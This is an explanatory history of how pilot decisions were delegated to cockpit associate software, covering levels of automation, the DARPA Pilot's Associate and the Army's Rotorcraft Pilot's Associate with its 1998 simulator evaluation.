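# Which decisions were delegated first in cockpit associate and loyal wingman programs

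## What a pilot decides, and how authority over a decision can be shared

A cockpit associate is software that assesses the situation around a combat aircraft, infers what the pilot intends, and offers or provides help. A loyal wingman is an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed one and takes orders from its crew. The United States calls its current generation collaborative combat aircraft, or CCA. Air forces have worked on cockpit associates since the early 1980s and on loyal wingmen since about 2000. In both, engineers and pilots have had to settle which of the pilot's decisions a machine may make, and on what terms.

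A fighter pilot, often alone in the aircraft, makes decisions that fall into nine rough classes:

- keeping the aircraft flying: holding attitude, speed and height, and staying clear of the ground
- managing its systems, such as fuel, engines and electrical power, and coping when one of them fails
- choosing what the displays show
- pointing the sensors: where the radar and cameras look, and for how long
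- planning a route and changing it in flight
- reacting to a threat, for instance by turning hard, releasing decoys or jamming a radar
- choosing tactics: whether to attack, from which side, with which aircraft in front
- identifying a target, which means judging that a radar return or an image is an enemy that the pilot may attack
- releasing a weapon: the decision and command to fire or drop it

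The classes differ in the time they allow and in how easily a pilot can undo a mistake. A wrong display page wastes a moment, a poor route wastes fuel and may lose the element of surprise, and a bomb can't be recalled once released. Automation began at the top of the list. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, dates aircraft automation to 1891, when Hiram Maxim patented a device for keeping an aircraft stable. By 1981 engineers were describing electronics that could save fuel either by advising the pilot or by working the throttles directly. These are different ways to share the same task, and describing them requires specific terms.

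### Authority, execution and responsibility

Authority is the right to decide whether an action will be taken. Execution is carrying the action out. Responsibility is being answerable for the outcome, whoever or whatever carried out the action. When an autopilot holds the height a pilot has set, it executes the pilot's decision but has no authority over the height. When a flight leader orders another pilot to fire, the leader exercises authority and the other pilot executes, and both may have to answer for the result.

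Delegation means giving a machine permission to decide or act within stated limits. It can transfer execution alone or some authority as well, but responsibility is harder to transfer. In the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), Mica Endsley, the service's chief scientist, proposed passing control of tasks, subsystems and even whole vehicles back and forth between people and software. But she left authority and responsibility for warfare with airmen, and treated human decisions over the use of weapons as a fixed requirement under Pentagon policy.

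### One new route, three arrangements

Suppose a pilot is flying a planned route toward a target when the radar of an anti-aircraft missile site comes on ahead. Onboard software works out a detour to the south that stays outside the missiles' range but uses some extra fuel and adds two minutes. What happens next depends on how the designers and the pilot have chosen to share authority over the route.

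Under approval before action, the software draws the detour on the map, and the aircraft turns only after the pilot accepts. If the pilot is busy and does not answer, the aircraft keeps flying toward the missile site.

Under a veto arrangement, the same detour appears with a countdown of, say, ten seconds, and the autopilot flies the turn unless the pilot refuses in that time. A busy pilot is now safe from the missiles, but the autopilot may fly into airspace that the pilot knows another friendly flight is using, because the software lacks that information.

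A pilot who gives standing permission makes the decision in advance. For example, the pilot tells the system before take-off that it may steer around any missile site without asking, provided that it stays inside a set corridor, keeps a set fuel reserve and reaches the target no more than three minutes late. In flight, the software turns the aircraft and then reports the turn. The pilot has approved such detours in general without seeing this one, so the quality of the decision depends on how well those limits suit the situation.

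The detour is the same in all three arrangements, and the autopilot could fly it in each. They differ mainly in how the pilot's silence is treated. It counts as refusal in the first and consent in the second, and has no effect in the third. A designer can also combine them, for example by letting a pilot who has given standing permission still cancel any single turn. To override is to cancel or replace what the other party is doing, and a machine may also have the power to override a pilot.

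Standing permission also raises the question of how much detail the pilot must give. At one extreme, the pilot programs every heading and height. At the other, the pilot states only a goal, such as reaching the target by a certain time. In playbook control, which falls between the two, the pilot picks from a set of rehearsed manoeuvres, much as a team calls a play. Broad orders should save work, but the U.S. Air Force paper also cites evidence that people who queue a long sequence of tasks for a machine lose track of what is happening.

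### What people and machines do well

The problem of dividing work in this way is older than any cockpit associate. In 1951 ten American psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University studied the future of air traffic control. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues, 1951), contained a comparison that engineers still call Fitts's list.

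| People did better | Machines of 1951 did better |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to a signal, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, which includes calculation |
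| Reasoning inductively, from cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The psychologists had measurements to support some of these entries. In one flight experiment, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin recovering the aircraft once they could see their instruments. An autopilot would have begun much sooner. The group acknowledged that other entries were little more than informed opinion and warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do. The warning was sound, since software now matches or beats people at several things in the left-hand column, including pattern recognition.

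Engineers still use the list, and de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend it as a simple theory that captures the main regularity of automation, which is that designers hand over a function when the machine performs it better. Critics whom they discuss object that the list assigns each job permanently to one side, although many jobs could pass between the two as conditions change. Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further and rejected the whole exercise. They argued that giving a computer a task changes the human's job and creates new, often unexpected weaknesses, rather than simply removing an old one.

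The list has a more basic gap when applied to combat aircraft. It helps predict which tasks a machine will be able to execute, but not who should have authority over them. A computer can send the electrical signal that releases a bomb faster and more reliably than a thumb can press a button. If performance were the only criterion, weapons release would have been among the easiest functions to hand over.

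Elsewhere in the report, Henneman and colleagues proposed that, other things being equal, whoever is best informed should make the decision, close to where the information originates. A pilot knows about the ice on the wings and the fuel in the tanks, while a ground controller knows about traffic over a wide area. This principle can favour giving the decision to software when an aircraft's computer receives threat reports that its pilot has had no time to read.

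They were also wary of asking people to supervise automatic equipment. People grow bored and inattentive when they have little to do, and someone who has stopped following events cannot take over sensibly in an emergency. The psychologists therefore suggested that machines should monitor people instead, with equipment that would stop anyone from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. This was in effect an argument for letting machines override people in a narrow matter of safety, three decades before the first cockpit associates.

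### A scale from human action to machine action

The best-known ladder of automation came from the sea. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and described ten degrees of sharing between operator and computer. The version that most later writers use appeared in a paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In paraphrase, the steps run as follows:

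1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
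10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

Most arguments about military autonomy concern the line between step 5, approval before action, and step 6, the veto. People commonly say that a human is "in the loop" when the machine cannot act without human approval, and "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while a human supervises and can step in. Human-factors researchers also use "out of the loop" to describe a supervisor who no longer knows what the automation is doing. A pilot may therefore have the formal right to stop a machine but be too unaware of what it is doing to use that right.

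A veto is only as useful as the pilot's time, information and attention allow. Several decades of research support this. According to the U.S. Air Force paper, vigilance can decline after as little as 30 minutes of monitoring, and people overseeing automation are slow to notice a fault and then slow to diagnose it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation in industrial plants may make operators' difficulties worse when designers leave them responsible for handling abnormal conditions.

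The scale has no step for permission given in advance. A machine that reroutes the aircraft and then tells the pilot looks like step 7, whether the pilot set careful limits an hour earlier or never had a say. The scale describes what happens at the moment of action but not who decided the arrangement beforehand. British researchers later made that earlier decision central to the design of a cockpit assistant.

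### Why one number is not enough

A second weakness of the scale is that it assigns a single level to a whole task. Parasuraman and colleagues instead divided any task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In the missile-site example, a receiver picks up the radar signal with no human help and software estimates the missiles' range, so gathering and analysis are almost fully automatic. But the software may only suggest a detour, which is level 4, and the pilot may fly the turn by hand. Calling the whole aircraft "level 4" or "level 8" would therefore be misleading.

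The same unevenness appears between functions. By 2015, some F-16 fighters had a system that detects an impending crash into the ground, takes control at the last moment, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. The U.S. Air Force paper gives this system as an example of full autonomy. An F-16 with the system is near the top of the scale for avoiding the ground but near the bottom for deciding to fire, so a single rating can't describe the whole aircraft.

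Experiments also suggest that the choice of function matters more than the amount of automation. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), people controlled a changing simulated task under different divisions of labour with a computer. Performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Having the computer select among the options lowered workload and improved people's understanding of the situation, but barely improved performance. In a later paper for the U.S. Air Force, Endsley cites other studies in which automating decisions raised workload, and concludes that people maintain a better understanding of the situation when automation gathers information or carries out tasks. These findings are not entirely consistent, but they make it unsafe to assume that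 each higher level of automation further reduces the pilot's workload.

By the late 2010s, specialists disagreed about whether to keep using such ladders. When the engineer David Kaber defended them, Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the frameworks were suffering a "crisis of confidence" that Kaber's remedies could not resolve. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber had acknowledged the complaint, among others, that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. That complaint matters most where weapons are involved. The ladder is still useful as shorthand for a single decision at a single stage, but it works badly as a rating for a whole aircraft.

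### Five questions for any program

A description that survives these objections has to take one function at a time. Five questions do most of the work:

1. Who proposes the action?
2. Who approves it, and does approval come case by case, by silence, or in advance?
3. Who carries it out?
4. Who can stop it, and how long do they have?
5. Did anyone only simulate the function, or fly it, or put it into service?

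Under the veto arrangement, the software would propose the detour around the missile site, the pilot would approve it by staying silent, the autopilot would fly it, and the pilot would have ten seconds to stop it. A reader would still need the fifth answer to know whether pilots anywhere rely on such an arrangement.

The three conditions in that last question differ greatly. In a simulator, the designers choose the threats, the sensors usually work as specified, and a bad detour kills nobody. A test flight adds real weather and equipment, but the crew is prepared, follows a plan and can stop the test. In service, ordinary squadrons use the function routinely, with worn parts and against opponents who try to deceive it. Someone must also have paid to certify and maintain it, and pilots must be willing to leave it switched on. Many functions that worked in demonstrations never reached service,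 some because they were unreliable and others because funding ended or the aircraft meant to carry them was never built.

A history based only on demonstrations would therefore greatly overstate how much authority machines have held. In 2015, more than thirty years after work on cockpit associates began, the U.S. Air Force reported that pilots on the ground still controlled most of its remotely piloted aircraft mainly by hand, from one waypoint to the next, or through flight management computers.

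## The Pilot's Associate, 1983 to 1992: plans that needed the pilot's consent

In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, launched Strategic Computing, a program to advance artificial intelligence and the computers that would run it. One of its military applications was the Pilot's Associate, an electronic assistant for the pilot of an advanced single-seat fighter, which DARPA developed jointly with the U.S. Air Force. The project began in February 1986, according to a paper by three Air Force officers, Carl Lizza, Sheila Banks and Michael Whelan, in *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991), published by AGARD, NATO's aerospace research group.

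The problem was the workload of a pilot flying alone. In a two-seat fighter, a second person can work the radar and watch for threats. A lone pilot has to do both while flying, and sensors, weapons and enemy defences were becoming more complicated. Engineers planned to build what they called a "black box back seater" from expert systems, which are programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. Such programs were already helping to diagnose blood diseases and search for minerals.

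The main first-phase contracts went to McDonnell Aircraft, which worked on attacking ground targets, and Lockheed, which worked on air combat. *Pilot's Associate Demonstration One* (Pohlmann and Payne, 1988) reports that Boeing engineers built four prototype expert systems and connected them to a flight simulator.

### Two assessors, two planners and an interface

Banks and Lizza (1991), in *Pilot's Associate*, describe five cooperating subsystems:

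- Situation assessment tracked the outside world, including threats and targets.
- System status tracked the health of the aircraft.
- The mission planner maintained the overall plan and its route.
- The tactics planner responded to immediate threats.
- The pilot-vehicle interface chose what to display and tried to work out what the pilot was doing.

Another component, the executive, coordinated the others. In McDonnell's version, the subsystems exchanged results through a "blackboard", a shared store that each could write to and read from.

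The assessors had to judge what an event meant for the mission. A conventional warning light shows the pilot that a part has failed. The system status function also offered options for coping with the failure, according to *A blackboard approach for diagnosis in Pilot's Associate* (Pomeroy and Irving, 1990). McDonnell's later version kept simple models of fuel, sensors, weapons and other resources, and marked each as usable or failed. If the current attack plan assumed a working sensor and that sensor failed, the software flagged the broken assumption and the planner looked for an alternative.

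### One missile site, from detection to new route

McDonnell's Demonstration 2X, scheduled for February 1989, shows how the parts worked together. A simulated aircraft with the performance of an F-15 flies at 200 feet and 450 knots toward a column of tanks. Soon after it crosses the front line, the search radar of an unknown surface-to-air missile site comes on.

Situation assessment estimates whether the radar is searching or tracking, how soon the aircraft will come within range, and when the site could first fire. It also flags any segments of the planned route that are within the missiles' range.

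The planner then decides how much of the mission to change, mainly by how far away the site is. If the site is far off, the planner reworks as much of the mission as necessary, including the attack and the way home. If the site is close, it changes only the threatened segments. To find a route, it searches a "danger map", which scores each point by how lethal the known missiles are there and whether the terrain hides an aircraft from them. For a large change, it picks a few waypoints, then fills in the path between them. Finally, it adjusts speed and fuel so that the aircraft still reaches the target on time.

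At this point the route was a proposal. Under rules the program wrote down in 1990, the pilot could accept it, reject it, simply start flying it, or ignore it. Once the aircraft was following a route, a monitor compared its fuel, speed and position with the plan.

The software had more freedom with sensors and displays. As the simulated aircraft neared its target, the Pilot's Associate selected a ground-mapping radar mode at long range, an infrared camera at short range, and then the sensor on the Maverick missile. Just after weapons launch, a second missile site appeared, with the aircraft already within its lethal range. The software planned a quick way out, while the pilot used a large terrain display to judge where the site could detect the aircraft.

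### When an action counts as consent

An assistant that asks for confirmation of every step creates work at the worst moment. The designers therefore wanted software that could recognise a pilot's goal from what the pilot was already doing, which engineers call intent inference. McCoy and Boys, in *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, describe it as running a model of the pilot backwards. An ordinary model of human performance starts with a situation, works out what it demands, selects a plan and predicts the pilot's actions. Intent inference starts with the action:

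1. The software registers something the pilot does, such as moving the throttle, touching a display, aiming the helmet sight or speaking a command.
2. It checks whether the action fits a procedure that it already believes the pilot is carrying out. A good fit strengthens that belief, which the software can hold as a probability.
3. If the action does not fit, either the belief was wrong or the pilot has begun a second task alongside the first. The software needs more information to tell which.
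4. It uses the phase of the mission, recent tasks and current threats to choose among the purposes that the action might serve.

For example, a pilot who opens the systems menu is clearly asking for information about the aircraft's systems. If the engine has been showing signs of trouble, the software can infer that the pilot wants the detailed engine page.

The same method could establish that a pilot had adopted a plan. Rouse and Hammer's *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems* says that a plan in the Pilot's Associate became "active" when the pilot accepted a proposal or when the interface interpreted the pilot's actions as pursuit of that plan. The active plan then determined what information the pilot saw.

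This saves a button press but makes consent ambiguous. Suppose the software has proposed a detour to the south, and the pilot turns south for another reason, perhaps to keep clear of a friendly aircraft. The interface treats the turn as acceptance and starts displaying information for the detour. The pilot must then notice the mistake and correct it. In that respect the arrangement is closer to a veto than to approval before action, and it may be weaker than an ordinary veto because no countdown warns the pilot that a decision is about to take effect.

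A mistaken inference does little harm if it only produces a wrong display. It could do more harm in McDonnell's Demonstration 3, where starting a task could also trigger any actions "authorized for automation". The software could then carry out a step that the pilot had authorised for a different plan.

Rouse and Hammer warned that the interpretation process could activate a plan that should not be active. They questioned the rules behind it because of how engineers had developed them. The engineers had collected knowledge from experts on paper forms, then heavily revised and restructured it to make the software perform adequately. They rarely asked the experts whether those revisions were sound. Rouse and Hammer proposed checking the rules by questioning pilots about their goals and plans during real piloting tasks.

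### Rules to keep the pilot in charge

Hammer had also drafted a set of "Principles of Interaction" for the program in April 1990. Lizza and three colleagues presented examples that September at a workshop of the American, British and German air forces, whose proceedings appeared as Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992). In paraphrase:

- The pilot is in charge.
- The pilot may approve or reject a plan explicitly and with little effort, before the mission, or implicitly by acting. The pilot may also ignore a plan, "with predictable results".
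- Controlling the software must take less effort than the software saves.
- The software must behave predictably.
- The software monitors the pilot, and the pilot does not have to monitor the software.
- The software must report the events that the pilot has marked as important.

The second rule combines several different forms of authority. Explicit approval means the pilot agrees before the software acts, and approval before the mission is standing permission. Implicit approval depends on the software correctly inferring what the pilot wants. The phrase about ignored plans requires only that the pilot know what will happen, so a designer could treat silence as refusal for one function and consent for another without breaking the rule.

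Lockheed's team built a Mission Support Tool that let the pilot give permission before a flight by setting whether the human or the software would perform particular tasks at each stage. Lizza and colleagues compared the result to the unwritten contract that two crew members develop as they fly together. They also admitted that if the software took on tasks as the pilot's workload rose, the pilot would not always know who was responsible for what. They left the question of whether such confusion was tolerable to later real-time tests.

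The fifth rule reflected a change in how the program saw the pilot's role. McCoy and Boys had expected intent inference to turn the pilot from an operator into a system manager, who says what should happen without specifying how. By 1990, Lizza and colleagues said the program had "reversed entirely" an early view of the pilot as a manager who monitors recommendations and approves or disapproves them. They considered people ill-suited to monitoring and poorly motivated to do it, and research on vigilance supports them. But implicit approval is safe only if the pilot checks the software's conclusions, and a pilot who has stopped watching the software is unlikely to check them.

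Others at the workshop doubted that the first rule could hold without exception. One discussion group noted that aircrew were naturally concerned about losing control, but concluded that "we cannot expect the pilot to be in control in all circumstances". It considered authority a matter for policy as much as for research. Lizza and colleagues themselves thought a fully developed associate could probably take over from a disabled pilot, who could neither approve nor object, and keep the aircraft safely in the mission.

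### Setting autonomy function by function

In 1988 Krobusek, Boys and Palko proposed a more orderly way to divide authority. They defined a small set of system configurations, called levels of autonomy, that each specified how much freedom the software had in every subfunction. The pilot would choose a level while planning the mission, prepare others for foreseeable contingencies, and change levels in flight when necessary.

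A level here is a complete set of permissions, unlike a step on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At one level, for example, the software might change displays freely and suggest routes but not release decoys. At another, meant for heavily defended territory, it might also release decoys without asking. The pilot could switch between them with a single selection instead of resetting dozens of functions under fire.

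Terry Emerson and John Reising, cockpit specialists at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, quoted the definition in the Wright Laboratory proceedings and explained what was new about it. Designers had normally fixed the degree of automation early in an aircraft's development, but adjustable levels let the pilot give the software more authority in one phase of a mission than in another. The drawback was that the pilot had to remember which configuration was in force. Workshop participants pointed out that airline crews already faced a similar problem with the "open descent" mode of the Airbus A320.

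Emerson and Reising also separated conscious delegation from implied consent. A pilot delegates consciously by saying "Fix it" after a system failure, or by naming a new target and leaving the software to handle navigation, fuel and the selection of stores. Their example of implied consent was an attack by several missiles at once. The pilot sees one and begins a hard manoeuvre that takes all of the pilot's attention. The software uses decoys and electronic jamming against the others without waiting for permission. In their view, the pilot had already consented by accepting the mission's objectives and the general rules for the human-machine team.

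That is a good argument for releasing decoys, because a missile leaves little time to ask the pilot and wasting a flare is a small loss. It would be a poor argument for actions with larger or less predictable consequences. Almost any action could serve a mission's objectives, so consent to those objectives sets few limits unless someone also lists the actions it covers.

The program's designs and proposals treated the main functions as follows:

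| Function | What the software could do without asking | Status by 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing threats and aircraft health | Assess continuously and report | Simulator |
| Choosing displays | Select and schedule them, while taking account of the pilot's own selections | Simulator |
| Setting sensors for an attack | Select modes suited to the phase of the attack | Simulator |
| Changing the route or tactics | Prepare a plan, which still needed explicit, advance or implied consent | Simulator |
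| Releasing decoys and jamming | Act under implied consent, in Emerson and Reising's proposal | Concept |
| Using weapons | Prepare them for the mission, while the pilot concentrated on employing them | Simulator |

### What ran, and how fast

The demonstrations tested whether the subsystems could work together, and the clearest measurements concerned computing speed.

| Demonstration | What ran | Speed |
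|---|---|---|
| McDonnell, Demonstration 2 (June 1988) | One of six planned mission segments with fully integrated software | About two hours of computing for each minute of flight |
| Lockheed, Demonstration 2 | A narrow part of a realistic mission | About six times slower than real time |
| McDonnell, Demonstration 2X (scheduled for February 1989) | A skeleton system in a full cockpit simulator | Real time, with the danger map calculated beforehand |
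| Lockheed, Demonstration 3 | A more complicated mission with deeper knowledge | About six times slower than real time |
| McDonnell, Demonstration 3 (scheduled for October 1990) | Attacks on ground targets by a simulated F/A-18, with the danger map updated during the mission | A real-time framework with limited functions |

Lizza, Banks and Whelan called McDonnell's improvement between its first two demonstrations impressive, but they would claim no more than that. The danger map took several minutes to compute, so preparing it in advance removed a heavy computing load from the test. Many other functions existed only in outline. A harder set of threats could also have slowed the route planner considerably.

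They traced the original failure to McDonnell's decision to design its software for a hypothetical future computer with a very large number of processors working in parallel. Studies had suggested that 70 to 90 percent of the work in a rule-based system was pattern matching, which such a machine could divide up well. The team therefore broke the system's knowledge into many tiny rules, but ran them on six specialised workstations and a small general-purpose computer. At each step of the simulation, every subsystem had to run its rules and copy its changes to the others before the next step could begin.

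For Demonstration 2X, the team rebuilt the communications and control structure and recoded much of the rest in five months. It grouped knowledge into larger units, used more conventional code and let the subsystems communicate without waiting for one another. DARPA had meanwhile redirected the program toward processors that an existing or planned aircraft could carry. According to the officers, the program had begun by looking for uses for artificial intelligence, but it now started from what the pilot's assistant had to do and accepted any technique that worked.

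Faster processors alone would not be enough, because several urgent problems can arise at once in combat and the best answer is useless if it comes too late. McDonnell's researchers built a small prototype that ranked tasks by importance and urgency and shifted computing effort to the most pressing ones. It looked for the best response when there was time and otherwise produced an acceptable one. The team tested the prototype's approach in three scenario situations and used the ideas in the main system.

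None of these results established that the Pilot's Associate would help a pilot survive or hit a target. Lizza and colleagues reported encouraging preliminary studies and subjective evaluations but left experimental validation to Demonstration 4. This full-mission, real-time simulation with a pilot in the cockpit was to end the second phase, which began in early 1990.

### Why the full system did not enter service

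Pomeroy and Irving expected the Pilot's Associate to fly in fighters of the late 1990s, and in 1990 Lizza and colleagues expected a flight test within five to seven years. No air force put the full system into service, and the engineers themselves described several obstacles that success in a simulator could not remove.

The software first had to fit inside an aircraft. McDonnell had written most of its prototype in LISP, a language popular in artificial intelligence research, but moving it into military avionics meant converting it to another language, Ada. The second-phase team used C++ as an intermediate step because the operating software for running Ada across several processors was immature. Workshop participants warned that translating LISP into Ada might be harder than expected and produce inefficient code.

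Compact rules that leave much of the reasoning implicit run faster and need less memory, but people find it easier to build and maintain a large body of knowledge when the reasoning is explicit. Perschbacher, Levi and Hoffman (1991) argue in *The importance of implicit and explicit knowledge in a pilot's associate system* that a fielded pilot's associate would need both forms. Their solution was to use machine learning to convert the explicit form into the implicit one, which was the subject of a ten-person-year research project.

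Testing was probably the most fundamental problem. Rouse and Hammer observed that flight tests are designed, so they are unlikely to include conditions their planners have not thought of. Simulators have the same limitation. The more situations an associate has to interpret, the harder it is to show that it will interpret them correctly. Edward Gliatti of Wright Laboratories, who evaluated the AGARD symposium, called for better verification methods and concluded that developers would have to introduce pilot aids gradually to win pilots' confidence.

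Gliatti found more progress in smaller projects such as the Adaptive Tactical Navigation program, which developed software to manage an aircraft's navigation sensors and respond when one failed or an enemy jammed it. Four contractor pilots and two Air Force pilots tried the software in an F-16 simulator, and the developers reported that it improved crews' ability to engage a target. The pilots wanted accurate, reliable navigation that worked in the background. Gliatti credited the project's maturity partly to its small size and limited complexity. The comparison suggests that a narrow function was easier to hand over because engineers could define success and pilots had little reason to supervise each step.

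Lizza and colleagues noticed that the second and third demonstrations required little pilot action to complete difficult missions, and asked whether the aircraft needed a pilot at all. They concluded that some roles might not need one, but that limits in sensors and data interpretation would severely restrict an autonomous aircraft. They thought it more likely that piloted and semi-autonomous aircraft would work together. The more immediate successor, however, was a helicopter project, the U.S. Army's five-year, $80 million Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate. According to *User acceptance of an intelligent user interface*, it extended the earlier work.

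## The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, 1993 to 1999: managing displays and sharing tasks

The U.S. Army began the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate to give helicopter crews the kind of help that the Air Force had designed for lone fighter pilots. Merkel (1987) had discussed such a transfer early in the fighter program, in *Rotorcraft Applications of DARPA's Pilot's Associate*. The Army's contract number dates from 1993, although *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) puts the award in 1995. McDonnell Douglas won the contract and merged with Boeing during the work. Honeywell was a partner in developing the cockpit interface.

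The Army intended the system for an attack and scout helicopter with two pilots. By one informal estimate, crews of its existing Apache helicopters spent nearly a third of their time dividing the work by telling each other what they were doing, what they planned to do and what they wanted the other to do. With software added to such a crew, each task could go to either pilot or to the software. The software must also infer two people's intentions, and a display change that suits one pilot may be no use to the other.

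The engineers divided the system into two layers. The lower layer, the Advanced Mission Equipment Package, contained better sensors, communications and targeting aids, each of which worked without reference to the crew's goals. The upper layer, the Cognitive Decision Aiding System, combined their output, assessed the battlefield and the aircraft's condition, and planned routes, attacks, reconnaissance, communications, sensor use and protection against threats. The Cockpit Information Manager in this upper layer controlled what the crew saw.

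### How the Cockpit Information Manager arranged a cockpit

Before a flight, the team loaded a network of the mission's tasks, with alternative ways to perform each one. It also recorded what information each task required and where pilots preferred to find it. In flight, the manager recalculated the cockpit's arrangement whenever the set of active tasks changed:

1. It chose who should do each task from combinations of pilot, copilot and automation that the crew had approved in advance.
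2. It listed the information those people would need, in order of priority.
3. It matched each item to a symbol, page or sound, and to a display that could carry it.
4. It estimated the crew's workload and scored the whole arrangement.
5. If time remained, it looked for an arrangement with a better score. Otherwise it sent the best one so far to the displays.

The score included penalties for moving things around. According to Funk and Miller's *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition*, the manager could still put information where a pilot did not expect it, but only if the gain outweighed the penalty. Miller, the lead designer, explains in *Rules of Etiquette* (2000) that pilots and engineers set the relative weights by comparing the design goals in pairs. Most recalculations changed nothing the crew could see.

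The designers also had the manager choose and adjust standard pages rather than compose new ones, because military pilots train on fixed display formats. But the designers were willing to give up some of the crew's freedom of choice if that produced a faster reaction.

### Six behaviours in a two-minute encounter

In *User acceptance of an intelligent user interface*, Christopher Miller of Honeywell and Matthew Hannen of Boeing explain the manager's six behaviours with a scenario. A helicopter is flying toward the area it will scout when it meets an unexpected enemy. The crew manoeuvres to avoid detection, scans with its sensors and sends a brief sighting message, or spot report. It then decides to attack, picks a firing position, engages the enemy and leaves.

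**Estimating intent.** When the sensors detected the enemy, the software automatically started a task called "actions on contact". The sensors of the time could not detect small-arms fire, so the software also compared the crew's behaviour with stored templates. If the pilot began evasive turns, swung the weapons round and used the radio in a typical pattern, it could infer that someone was shooting and start the task. This change to the task list was almost invisible, but all the other behaviours depended on it. Either pilot could replace a wrong inference by pressing buttons on the instrument panel.

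**Selecting pages.** Each crew member had three large displays. On contact with the enemy, the manager would usually show a sensor page, a tactical map and a page of flight instruments. Once the crew decided to attack, the manager could replace the copilot's flight page with a weapons page. A copilot who still wanted the flight page could override the choice.

**Selecting and removing symbols.** On the way in, the map showed the route and its checkpoints. When the threat appeared, the manager removed most of those symbols and drew the enemy's position, the range of its weapons and the ground from which it could see the helicopter. The manager might remove something the pilot still needed, in which case the pilot could correct the selection.

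**Placing windows.** When the software recommended a firing position, it opened a window with nine scores that explained the choice. In its usual place, the window might have covered the enemy's symbols, so the manager moved it to cover as little as possible, or at least only less important symbols, while keeping it near where pilots expected it. Pilots could correct the placement, but they first had to find the window.

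The manager panned and zoomed the map to show what the crew needed, which was a wide area in transit and detail around the enemy and possible escape paths when under threat. The pilots could change the setting back.

For these four display behaviours, the manager made a change without the crew's prior approval or a countdown in which they could veto it, and the crew could then undo it. The manager in effect had standing permission, which pilots could withdraw by switching off any behaviour on a page called TAILOR, before or during a flight.

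**Allocating tasks.** This behaviour covered who did the work as well as what the crew saw. The crew might approve three ways to send a spot report: the copilot writes it, the automation writes it and the copilot approves it, or the automation sends it alone. The manager would then pick one based on workload and any preference the pilots had recorded. The second option requires approval before action and the third gives standing permission, so the software would be choosing whether to consult a human about that report. The crew kept control by deciding beforehand which options the manager could choose from.

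### What eight pilots accepted

In February and March 1998, the team tested the system in Boeing's full-mission simulator at Mesa, Arizona. Over two weeks, four two-pilot crews received an average of 10.8 hours of simulator training and 13.9 hours of classroom instruction each. Every crew then flew 14 partial missions of 20 to 50 minutes, half with the complete associate and half with only the advanced equipment. After that, each crew flew four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes, two in each condition, with the order balanced across crews. People played the roles of headquarters, friendly artillery and up to three accompanying helicopters. The crews chose their own tactics.

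Both conditions included the advanced sensors, so the comparison isolated what the associate software added. *Subjective Measurement Assessment in a Full Mission Scout-Attack Helicopter Simulation* (Heers and Casper, 1998) describes a separate test, also with four crews, that compared this advanced equipment with a baseline package with fewer devices and shorter sensor ranges. The "unaided" crews at Mesa therefore had better equipment than the baseline package.

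Time and money ran short before the Mesa tests, so the team left out task allocation and implemented intent estimation only for actions on contact. That left four display behaviours for pilots to rate directly on a five-point scale. The team had decided in advance that an average of 3.5 would be satisfactory, and three of the four behaviours met that standard. Pilots generally rated the behaviours between "of use" and "of considerable use".

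Pilots accepted symbol selection most readily, judging by how often they remembered correcting the software. On average they reported overriding the four behaviours between "seldom" and "now and then", but symbol selection notably less often. The weaker behaviours were probably window placement and map control, since the team planned to make window positions more predictable and accurate and to give the software finer control of the map. Pilots probably accepted symbol selection more readily because removing a route line leaves the rest of the map where it was, whereas moving a window or rescaling the map forces them to search again. The ratings are not strictly comparable, however, because the question on panning and zooming was about how well pilots understood the situation, and the other questions were about usefulness.

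Pilots said the software "frequently" recognised contact with an enemy when it should have (4.15 out of 5). They said it started the contact task when they meant to fly on past the threat somewhere between "seldom" and "now and then" (2.40). Deliberate attacks were also a problem, because a crew that has planned an attack does not want help designed for a surprise encounter. The designers planned better ways to suppress the response in those cases.

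Pilots rated themselves more than half a point more effective with the associate as a whole across four kinds of mission task, including zone and area reconnaissance. They also completed the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which higher scores mean more work.

| Measure | Advanced equipment alone | With the associate |
|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 57 | 46 |
| Physical demand | 54.5 | 40.3 |
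| Time pressure | 62.1 | 45.7 |
| Effort | 62.6 | 48.5 |
| Frustration | 52.8 | 45.6 |

The differences in overall workload, physical demand, time pressure and effort were statistically significant, as was the reduction in mental demand. The difference in frustration was just short of significance. Pilots' ratings of their own performance on this questionnaire did not differ significantly, even though they believed they were more effective. The designers suggested that pilots may have judged themselves against how well they should have done with the cockpit they had.

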